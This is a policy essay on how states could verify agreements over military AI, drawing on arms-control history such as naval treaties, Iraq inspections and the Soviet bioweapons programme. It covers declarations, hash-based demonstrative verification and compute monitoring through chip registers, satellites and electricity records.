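Here Wₒ is what the watching state could get from a conflict after inspections, and V is what its rival gets if it has closed itself off again and failed to arm. The 1 is the value of the current round, and 1/(1−δ) is the value of the whole dispute. When Wₒ is 6, the left side is 9.9 and the right side is 10, so the agreement barely holds. If inspectors learned enough to raise Wₒ to 7, the left side would be 10.8, and the watching state would want so much that its rival would do better to expel the inspectors. No agreement would hold, even if the inspectors caught every violation.

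Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal fewer secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union be allowed to inspect each other's missile sites anytime, anywhere. American officials later decided they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed more limited visits. For one missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. Whether anyone can build an equivalent for AI depends partly on how easily an inspector can tell a banned system from a permitted one, and on how many other secrets are kept in the same place.

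### Warships, aircraft and Iraq

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. The model explains this quite well. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so foreign spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought it would soon hear "from one source or another" if a rival started a new battleship. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore included no inspections. Aircraft were much harder to monitor, because a factory making airliners could quickly switch to bombers.

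The Admiralty was too confident about details, and also thought there could be no real doubt about the size of a ship's guns. But when Japan built the battleship *Yamato* after leaving the treaties, it hid the ship so well that American intelligence underestimated its guns for most of the Second World War. Spies could tell that a very large ship existed but not exactly what it could do, and outsiders have the same trouble with a data centre.

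France wanted inspections for armies and air forces, but Britain refused. Privately, British officials were concerned that Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack while its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain's case shows that even a democracy with a free press and an elected parliament can have as much to fear from inspectors as other states.

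Coe and Vaynman say inspections could have worked, because Allied inspectors had successfully supervised German disarmament after 1919. Their evidence is that British and French officials thought so at the time. But Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) includes Germany in the same period among its examples of successful secret rearmament. The inspectors probably made large violations difficult, but they missed or could not stop several smaller ones.

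Iraq is a harder case. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The United States could not have confirmed this from outside, because Iraq had already hidden much of its nuclear work. Coe and Vaynman report that most of the biological programme was discovered only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, but it still obstructed inspectors.

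Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at a few kinds of site. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest demand would put the regime in danger. American leaders mostly took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons.

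Coe and Vaynman, following the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, reject the more familiar explanation that Saddam was bluffing Iran. Their claim that no evidence supports it is too strong, because Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses. Both motives could have been real, and both involve the same trade-off, since inspectors who proved Iraq had disarmed would also have shown it was weak.

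Coe and Vaynman also believe that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. This is the least convincing part of their argument. Inspectors returned in November 2002, entered presidential palaces and found no banned weapons programmes, and the United States invaded four months later. Some American leaders wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found. Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that both sides know how much danger inspections pose, but the Americans did not realise how much they posed to Saddam. Iraq is good evidence that the trade-off exists, but weaker evidence that solving it would have prevented the war.

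### Citizens as inspectors

If inspectors from abroad are too dangerous, a country's own citizens, employees, scientists and journalists might detect and report treaty violations instead. This is called societal verification. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested something like it in 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023). In the late 1950s, Lewis Bohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Seymour Melman of Columbia University developed the idea in more detail.

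Under what Melman called "inspection by the people", the treaty would make it a citizen's duty to report violations, and the inspectors would protect those who did. He estimated that secretly building 200 to 400 large missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work, and a single defector could reveal the whole project. To check that the authorities were not intercepting reports, inspectors would constantly post test letters to themselves from all over the country.

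A poll carried out for Melman's study in 1958 asked people in six countries about the idea.

| Country | Would make reporting secret weapons work a duty | Would report it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 54% | 50% |
| France | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 86% | 73% |
| India | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 80% | 83% |

Across the survey, 84 percent of scientists and engineers said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. But the question was about "someone" in their country secretly making forbidden weapons. It did not say that their own government was doing it, or that they might go to prison for reporting it. Melman warned that the answers did not predict how many people would come forward, though he thought that even half as many would be a great help.

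Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, revived the proposal after the Cold War in *Societal Verification* (1993). He thought technical inspection could police deep cuts in nuclear arsenals but not a complete ban, under which even a few hidden bombs would be dangerous. He wanted every country in the treaty to pass a law giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. Scientists would also keep a register of their colleagues and notice when people changed jobs or stopped publishing. Such changes can reveal even a secretive project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing.

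Rotblat conceded that citizen reporting would probably be ineffective in undemocratic countries, and that inspectors there would need to be much more vigilant. He still thought it could do some good. A dictator who signed the treaty would have to accept monitoring offices where citizens could bring information, and one who refused would attract suspicion and sanctions. Melman had been more pessimistic about the Soviet Union, where he thought inspectors would have to do almost all the work themselves unless the country's politics changed.

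#### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union had already shown how well a closed state could keep such a secret. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and producing biological weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet government signed it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which was supposed to make civilian medicines and vaccines but secretly worked on weapons. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

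In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Reports reached the West within months, and the United States accused the Soviet government of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States could not prove the charge, and some Western scientists accepted the official story for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, was the first senior scientist to describe the Soviet biological weapons programme to a Western government. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

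Melman's single defector did not appear for about fifteen years. Many workers knew only their own part of the programme, and those who knew more had families within reach of the security police. Melman had already written that a government ruling by terror might be able to keep its people silent.

The case also shows a limit of Coe and Vaynman's theory. They predict that states will not reach an agreement without inspections if baseline detection is too low, yet states signed this one. The United States had little to lose by signing, since it had already given up biological weapons in 1969. Coe and Vaynman could correctly answer that a treaty one side secretly breaks is not an agreement by their definition, but a government deciding whether to sign needs to know that unworkable treaties can look just like workable ones.

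#### Later criticism

By 2014 some supporters of societal verification had dropped the idea of recruiting citizens. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) defined the term as governments using information that people and expert groups produce anyway, such as social media posts and analyses of satellite images. It said the system should not depend on turning citizens into whistleblowers or "amateur spies", partly because most countries would treat a report to a foreign body about their own military as espionage or treason. The negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons left out a proposed "Rotblat clause" to protect people who reported violations.

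Critics from developing countries objected to the politics as well as the danger. In Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim's *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan of India argued that it might be irresponsible to encourage people in some countries to take part in societal verification. She also said that many people in former colonies see arms control as a tool of Western domination and would not want to help. Al-Sayed and colleagues point out that most independent analysts work in the United States and Western Europe and study countries that their own governments already distrust, so more openness could increase scrutiny of only one side.

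Societal verification has had some successes. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group based in Paris revealed undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Civil-society groups also publish an annual Landmine Monitor, which tracks how governments carry out the treaty banning landmines. Disarming Conflict's *Can civil society help to verify nuclear disarmament?* cites it as a precedent. But landmines injure people in fields and on roads, where others can see the damage, while few people can see which model a military command is running.

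### Could AI company employees report violations?

Some employees of AI companies know things an inspector would want to know. They may know whether their company has adapted a model for a weapon, posted engineers to a military base or removed a restriction at an army's request. They are less likely to know what the army then did.

The American law that protects whistleblowers at defence contractors does not cover reports to a foreign inspector. An employee who gave national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it could face up to ten years in prison. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

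China's secrecy and espionage laws are so vague that an employee could not know in advance which reports were safe to make. A Russian employee would be in a similar position, because Russia's 2012 treason law covers help to international organisations as well as foreign states.

A treaty could require each government to change its laws to protect whistleblowers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to pass criminal laws binding their own citizens. But the Initiative expects governments to insist on excluding classified information from any whistleblower protection. Employees would then be free to report mainly on unclassified work, which is already the easiest for outsiders to trace.

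A narrower rule might be more acceptable. The treaty could list a few facts that employees may report even if they are classified, such as whether the company has installed a model in a banned type of weapon. Employees would report these facts to a treaty inspector, not to a newspaper, and the inspector could use the report only to request a visit. Employees would also need protection from dismissal and prosecution, and possibly asylum for themselves and their families, as earlier supporters of citizen reporting proposed.

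Rotblat thought the authority should ignore anonymous reports, to discourage hoaxes. Applying this rule to AI companies in closed countries would be a mistake, because hardly anyone there could safely sign a report. Researchers could use the KnownSec files without knowing who had leaked them, and an inspector could likewise treat an anonymous report as a lead to check.

Even good protection for employees would help most where detection is already highest. In the worked example, American employees might raise τ from 0.5 to 0.6, but 0.5 was already enough. Chinese employees might raise it from 0.1 to 0.15, which is still less than half of the 0.31 that an agreement without inspections needs. Employees can tell inspectors where to look, but in a closed country their reports are unlikely to make inspections unnecessary.

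### Equal rights and unequal openness

Melman assumed that every country would accept the same inspections as the United States. Equal rules are easy to explain, and a government can agree to them without admitting that others trust it less. But if the United States and China each allow ten visits a year, the Americans learn what they can from those visits, while China also learns whatever American courts, newspapers and senators make public. American officials thought their country's openness put them at a similar disadvantage during the Cold War.

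The obvious alternative is for the closed country to allow more visits. In the model, detection on each side must be likely enough to deter cheating, whether the detection comes from a newspaper or an inspector.

Chinese officials could fairly object that their country would be giving up secrets for the sake of the agreement, while the United States would be taking credit for information it publishes for its own reasons. Inspections would probably also reveal more about China than about the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect them to reveal less in a country where much is already public and civilian companies own the sites, and more where the armed forces run the sites and the government also hides corruption or dissent. The PLA would have to worry about inspectors finding another problem like its faulty silos.

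That is a real drawback, but it does not entitle China to an agreement that nobody can check. If the necessary inspections would reveal too much, the two sides should choose a narrower promise. They could also use inspectors from a third country who report only whether a state has complied, though each side would have to trust that the other had not infiltrated the team. Better ways of monitoring compute from outside might also reduce the number of visits.

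American openness also has limits, and they matter most for the promises in question. If a promise concerns what a model does on classified networks, baseline detection may be low in both countries. Baseline detection is also too low in both when either side could arm quickly, because neither can reach the 0.91 needed in the faster version of the example. Equal inspections are fair in these cases because both countries need them.

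A reasonable treaty would give both sides the same right to request inspections and the same duty to accept them. It would set the number of visits separately for each promise, based on how much is still unknown. The United States should expect few visits to check facts it already publishes, but as many as China receives to check what it classifies. If American officials refused visits to check classified information while demanding them of the PLA, Chinese officials would be right to doubt that the United States meant to keep its promise.

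## Choosing commitments and exchanging declarations

Governments that want fewer inspections can choose promises that are easier to check. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how much this depends on the technology. It compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons, to see which ones states had managed to limit by agreement.

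### Two tests of a technology

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are developed the same way, how armies deploy the technology, and how quickly someone could convert one version into the other. When distinguishability is low, an agreement needs more monitoring.

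Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on how many jobs the technology can do and how cheap it is. High integration worsens the transparency–security trade-off, because an inspector who comes to look at one thing will see many others.

Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the mid-1960s the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. It also wanted to inspect space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space launches. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s they were putting missiles in silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

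Space weapons became harder to distinguish from other spacecraft. In 1967 states could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because American officials were confident they could recognise one. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

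States can often cope when only one of the two problems is present. Plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, but they are separate from a country's armed forces, so governments let international inspectors in. Warships do many jobs but are easy to recognise, so states relied on intelligence to verify the naval treaties between the world wars.

Vaynman and Volpe place technologies that fail both tests in a "dead zone". They put five technologies there, including drones and cyber weapons, and found only one agreement covering any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

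They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. This is a forecast, because AI was not among the 24 technologies, and their rules excluded anything that is only a component of a weapon. They also graded the technologies themselves, knowing which agreements had succeeded, so the pattern may be a little less clear than it looks. But the forecast is plausible for commercial language models, which are about as general-purpose as a technology can be.

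They advise limiting what states do with AI more than what states possess. Other governments can then watch for the effects, though they will learn of a breach only after it has caused damage.

### Five possible commitments

A promise can be easier to check than the technology behind it. For example, the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned using chemical and biological weapons in war, which soldiers would notice, but not producing them. The table grades five promises about military AI on the two tests. The grades are rough judgements and do not come from Vaynman and Volpe's data.

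| Commitment | Distinguishability | Integration | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties between AI companies and armed forces | Very low | Very high | Published contracts and tenders, leaks |
| No AI control of nuclear launch | Low | Low, but extremely secret | Laws, doctrine, official statements |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Low for the weapon, somewhat higher for its use | High | Wreckage, battlefield video, witnesses |
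| Declaring large training runs | High for size, low for purpose | High | Data centres, power supply, chip purchases |
| Notice of serious incidents | Moderate | High, but each notice covers one event | Crashes, casualties, a system suddenly withdrawn |

#### Why a ban on ties is the hardest to check

A tie between a company and an army has no physical form. The same model, engineers and cloud account can serve a transport ministry and an air force on the same day. To confirm that a company had no military customers, inspectors would need its contracts, accounts and staff records, and the same records from every integrator that resells its models. No government would give a rival that much access to its whole AI industry, and even if one did, the inspectors could still miss an engineer who helped informally.

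Open-weight models are another problem for the ban. If the ban allowed an army to download them, the PLA could go on using DeepSeek and Qwen as it does now. If the ban forbade this, companies would be responsible for users they cannot see. The ban would also affect companies unevenly, because an American company's breach would be easier to discover than a Chinese company's. And it would not apply to an army that trained its own models, which could be just as dangerous.

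#### The other four

No nuclear power will let a rival study the system that carries its launch orders. The integration test is misleading here. It implies that inspections should be tolerable because nuclear command is a niche use of AI, but it measures only how many other secrets an inspector might see, not how valuable one secret can be.

A promise not to let software launch missiles needs less checking than most, because a leader who breaks it gives up his own control over them. The temptation to break it is strongest for a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were lost, though it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. The promise also needs careful wording, since software that only advises a president during a ten-minute warning may influence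 the decision almost as much as software that makes it.

An autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely controlled one, and a software update can turn one into the other. Violating a limit on use, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people, at least leaves evidence, but a video of a strike seldom shows whether an operator approved it. A narrow definition can also leave a commitment with little effect. In 2022 China proposed banning only weapons that meet several conditions at once, including that nobody can stop them after launch. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little.

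The two sides could agree to declare every training run above a set threshold of computing, civilian or military, so they would not have to determine what each run was for. Very large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, and technical checks could help confirm what ran inside them. But the declarations would not reveal what an army later did with a model, and much useful military software needs far less computing than the threshold.

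Nuclear accidents are the nearest precedent for incident notices. In April 1986 the Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident only after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. Within months, states agreed on a convention requiring early notice of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. An AI failure releases no radiation for other countries to detect, so a government could easily keep quiet about one on its own territory. It has a better reason to report a fault that sends its drone over a rival's ship, because the rival could mistake the fault for an attack. States would probably keep a modest duty to report only incidents that another country could notice.

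### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* how discussions of military AI spread across international bodies in 2025. But none of the texts below gives anyone the right to check whether a government is complying.

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, summit in The Hague, 2023 | Joined | Joined | Not invited |
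| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Not joined | Not joined |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul summit, 2024 | Joined | Not joined | Not invited |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Not among the opponents | Against |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | Not among the opponents | Against |
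| Declaration of the A Coruña summit, 2026 | Not joined | Not joined | Not joined |
| UN committee vote for talks on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Against | Not among the opponents | Against |
| Mandate for autonomous-weapons talks, November 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |

The summits have lost support as their texts have become more specific. The 2023 call to action was general, and both the United States and China joined it. The Seoul blueprint called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China did not endorse it. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the summit's text.

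More than 50 governments have endorsed the American political declaration. Its recommended measures include reviewing new weapons for legality, training the people who use them, and making sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each government decides for itself whether it has carried out these measures.

The US–China statement is the most direct understanding between the two rivals. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government reported this in its own account of the meeting. The one-sentence statement does not mention early warning, targeting or the software that advises a leader, and neither side offered to show how it keeps the promise.

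#### Votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Britain, France and the United States voted against, though all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their own nuclear weapons. A vote against a resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government plans to do what it forbids.

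A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024. Explaining its opposition, the United States said it would reject any UN effort to "assert control over AI". The resolution set up a three-day exchange of views and gave the UN no control over AI. The exchange took place in Geneva in June 2026 and was the first UN meeting of its kind. Klare (2026) reports that the United States did not attend.

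China has therefore had a better voting record than the United States on these texts since 2025, but voting this way commits it to little, because the resolutions are not binding and none would have required the PLA to show anything to anyone.

#### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

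Support for a treaty has grown slowly. In 2025, 156 countries voted for a UN committee's resolution on the subject and 5 voted against, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries called for the talks to become negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. By then, a Peruvian diplomat had proposed that the members write a "draft protocol", which would be a binding treaty, by 2028.

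The convention's review conference weakened this in November. A group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an "instrument", and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward, but the Red Cross regretted it.

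The mandate at least commits the opponents to discussing a text. It is unclear whether that text will include any checking, but the convention's existing protocols are not encouraging, because they rely on reports and consultations, without inspections.

### What earlier exchanges of information achieved

If inspections are not possible, governments can start by exchanging declarations in which each describes its own forces. This is a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces suspicion without limiting any weapon. States have exchanged military information for decades, with mixed results.

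The UN Register of Conventional Arms has collected yearly reports on imports and exports of tanks, warships and other large weapons since the early 1990s. More than 120 governments reported in the best years, but far fewer do now. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States was listing its arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed in 2007. The register's best feature is that the seller and the buyer each report a sale, so readers can compare the two reports. They often disagree, usually because the governments count differently.

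The UN also asks governments to report their military budgets, in either a detailed table or a simplified form. China has used the simplified form. Two governments can therefore both claim to have reported even when one has disclosed much more than the other.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations about laboratories and outbreaks since 1987, but for most of that time more than half of them sent nothing. The Soviet government's declarations left out its enormous weapons programme. A declaration that nobody can check may therefore be worse than none if it leads other governments to relax.

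### Drafting a declaration that does not reward secrecy

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every AI system that recommends targets or controls weapons. Each side has 100 such systems, and outsiders already know of 80 American ones and 10 Chinese ones.

If diplomats agreed to trade new entries one for one, the Americans would run out after 20. Everyone would then know about all 100 American systems and only 30 Chinese ones, and China would have kept most of its secrets because it started with more of them. If entries that were already public also counted, China could get credit for declaring the 10 that its own award notices had revealed. The agreement should instead require each side to declare everything in a category by the same date, however much its press has already revealed.

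#### Common categories and equal detail

Both governments need to use the same definitions. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, point out that reports under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, used terms the treaty had defined, which made the two sides more accountable. "Military AI" would be a hopeless category, as CSET's very different counts of Chinese contracts show. A workable form could ask only:

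- what the system does, chosen from a fixed list such as "recommends targets" or "steers a weapon"
- which branch of the armed forces uses it
- whether a person must approve each attack, and at what rank
- whether it is on trial or in regular use
- which kind of model it relies on, and whether the supplier can change it after delivery

Both sides should give the same level of detail in each answer. If China writes "a certain algorithm", the United States should be free to do the same, and both should have to say how many entries they have shortened. An equal limit on that number would stop either side from hiding most of its list with vague descriptions.

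The form leaves out company names because China would fear that the United States would turn a list of the PLA's suppliers into a sanctions list. The record of the 1260H list makes this fear reasonable. The names also matter less than they seem to, because the promise is about what the systems do.

#### Sample checks

Inspectors do not need to examine every entry on a list. If a tenth of the entries are false, 20 random checks have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one false one. Each check could be quite limited. For example, an inspector from a neutral country could watch an officer approve a simulated attack.

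Random checks cannot find a system that is missing from the list. To estimate how many are missing, each government can compare the list with what it has secretly learned about its rival. If American intelligence knows of 20 PLA systems that have never been made public, and 15 of them are in the Chinese declaration, the declaration is probably about three-quarters complete. Systems already in the news are useless for this test because even a dishonest government would declare them.

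The estimate may be too generous, since spies tend to find the more conspicuous systems. Washington might also be unable to name the missing five without exposing its sources. China could run the same test on the American list, especially for work on classified networks.

### Showing compliance without a treaty

A government can also make a promise on its own and prove it is keeping that promise. Patton and Podvig, writing for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, call this demonstrative verification. The government states a clear obligation, publishes the procedure it will follow, and lets anyone check the result with tools such as commercial satellites.

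This could help closed countries most. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia each promised to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States did, because its military planning and budgets are so open. They think Russia probably did too, but are much less confident. Russia may have kept its promise just as fully but received less credit.

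Their main example is a state that promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos:

1. The state publishes a list of all 300 silos.
2. It writes a secret list of 200 empty ones and publishes a hash of each entry. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. It does not reveal the text, but if the state later changes the text, the code no longer matches.
3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as one run by the University of Chile, picks two entries, and the state reveals which silos they name.
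4. The state opens one of the two, chosen at random, while satellites watch. It has only a day's notice, which is too short to remove a missile unnoticed.

If the state secretly kept 150 missiles, it would have only 150 empty silos to put on its list of 200. If it filled the gap with 50 loaded silos, each check would have a 25 percent chance of picking one, and four checks over two years would catch the state about 68 percent of the time.

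But in this form the scheme would not stop a careful cheat, because the state could list 50 of the empty silos twice. Every silo it opened would then be empty, and the fraud would show only if both random entries named the same silo, which would happen about once in 400 checks. Patton and Podvig have the state reveal two entries for this reason, and admit that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. Revealing 20 entries at a time would raise that chance to nearly 40 percent, but would also disclose ten times as many locations.

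#### What this could do for AI

Satellite images can show that a silo is empty, but not that a command system contains no AI, so a government could not use them to prove that it has kept a model out of its nuclear forces.

Hashes would still be useful for declarations. A government could publish the hash of each entry on its list of military AI systems and keep the entries secret. If one of the systems later killed civilians, the government could reveal that entry, and anyone could confirm that the government had written the approval rules before the accident. The hashes would make it much harder to invent better rules afterwards, but they would not prove that officers had followed the original ones.

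Rivals may also refuse to attend a demonstration. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military attachés the launch canister of a missile that the United States said violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. American and allied officials stayed away, partly because the canister could not show how far the missile flew. A government planning a demonstration should ask its critics beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

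### The Chinese argument about transparency

Chinese officials have argued for decades that transparency favours the stronger side. A strong country loses little by showing its forces and may even frighten its rivals, but a weaker country that does the same shows its rivals what to attack. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms-control scholar, has explained that China's small nuclear force long deterred the United States partly because Americans could not be sure how many weapons would survive a first strike. Publishing the number and location of China's missiles would have reduced that doubt.

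Chinese officials add that intentions matter more than numbers. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has many more of them and has refused to make the same promise, so in the Chinese view it asks for figures while withholding more important information about its intentions. Applied to AI, the argument would be that the PLA should explain what it will and will not do with the technology, but need not list its systems until the two sides are closer to equal.

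The first half of this is a sound reason to hide weaknesses and locations, but not to hide the rule on who must approve an attack. The argument also weakens as China gains strength. China builds most of the world's small commercial drones and has the largest navy by number of ships, so in some fields the United States could now make the same argument.

Secrecy about numbers can also backfire, because rivals plan for the worst. China has built about 350 new missile silos. Independent experts cited by Patton and Podvig thought that about 30 held missiles, while the Department of Defense reported more than 100 at the end of 2025. Patton and Podvig suggest that China could show that most of the silos are empty in peacetime without saying exactly how many missiles it has.

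A government can change its intentions quickly, and outsiders cannot observe them directly, but they still matter. Britain has enough nuclear weapons to destroy American cities, yet Americans do not worry about this because they trust British intentions. That trust rests on decades of alliance and shared planning, which a public pledge cannot replace. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first was easiest to believe when China kept its warheads away from its missiles, because it could not have struck quickly. Loaded silos make the same promise harder to believe, even if China's intentions have not changed.

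China could meet its own standard by being more specific about its intentions for AI. The US Department of Defense has had a public directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012, which sets out who must review a new system before the armed forces may use it. The PLA has published nothing comparable. A Chinese directive would not reveal numbers or weak points, and other governments could compare its specific rules with the PLA's tenders. The United States could also clarify its own intentions by explaining how its commanders apply "any lawful use" to targeting.

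## Checking compliance and judging a suspected breach

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China as a test case. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run (the process of producing a new AI model) above a set size and let monitors follow it. Both countries would give up fairly little, since they could keep building bigger models and each would get some warning of what the other was about to have. Daley accepts that a country would refuse if it expected a short lead to become a lasting monopoly, because the warning would help its rival respond.

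The size limit largely determines how hard compliance is to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in four draft agreements, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a run of 10^27 would take about 20,000 H100 chips two years. About twenty chips could finish a run of 10^24 in the same time, and no known method would reliably find them. Monitors have the best chance of detecting a breach at the highest limit, so it is a fair test of monitoring.

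Monitors would have to find the chips and the buildings, and learn what the chips had been used for. The table draws mainly on two long surveys of methods, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) and Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The last column is a judgement that goes beyond both surveys.

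| Step | What it detects | Main cost | Readiness | Without a free press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and counts | Chips missing from declared sites | Access to factories and data centres | About a year | Works for new chips, less well for old ones |
| Satellite search | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts | Analysts' time | Ready | Works |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Power companies' data and many follow-up visits | Partly ready | Works only if the government supplies honest data |
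| Usage records | Undeclared runs at known sites | New equipment, possibly for every chip | Mostly years away | Works if inspectors can trust the equipment |
| Inspections and interviews | Hidden chips, false declarations | Exposure of other secrets | About a year | Inspections work, interviews much less |

### Counting the chips

Fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so monitors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre and require its owner to register it. Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, compare the chips with the register and leave cameras to record any removals. For the count to cover chips made in China, the Chinese government would have to open the plants of SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, to monitors.

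Chips already in use are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it could place only 15 percent of the total in particular buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, they would be enough for about fifty runs at the limit.

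A chip could also help prove where it is. Servers in known places would send it messages and time the replies, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would mean the chip was nearby. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but a government that extracted the key could put it in another machine and make a missing chip seem to be in place. Scher and Thiergart expected this location check to take two to four years to develop.

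### Finding undeclared data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a fairly small building. The cooling equipment for a data centre a tenth of that size looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

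These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could conceal 10,000 chips and possibly 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult. They also note that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Still, satellites are the one method that works equally well over both countries, whatever their secrecy laws.

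A cheat could also split the training run among many small sites. In ordinary training the chips exchange results constantly, so companies put them in one building. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates only occasionally. Parshall considers sites of 16 chips, the most that one draft treaty would let an owner keep unregistered. A run on 20,000 chips would need 1,250 such sites, and probably more because the small machines have limited memory.

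#### Electricity records

A 16-chip site uses electricity day and night, about as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use much less when they are closed, so Parshall expects that a site with its own meter would be easy to spot.

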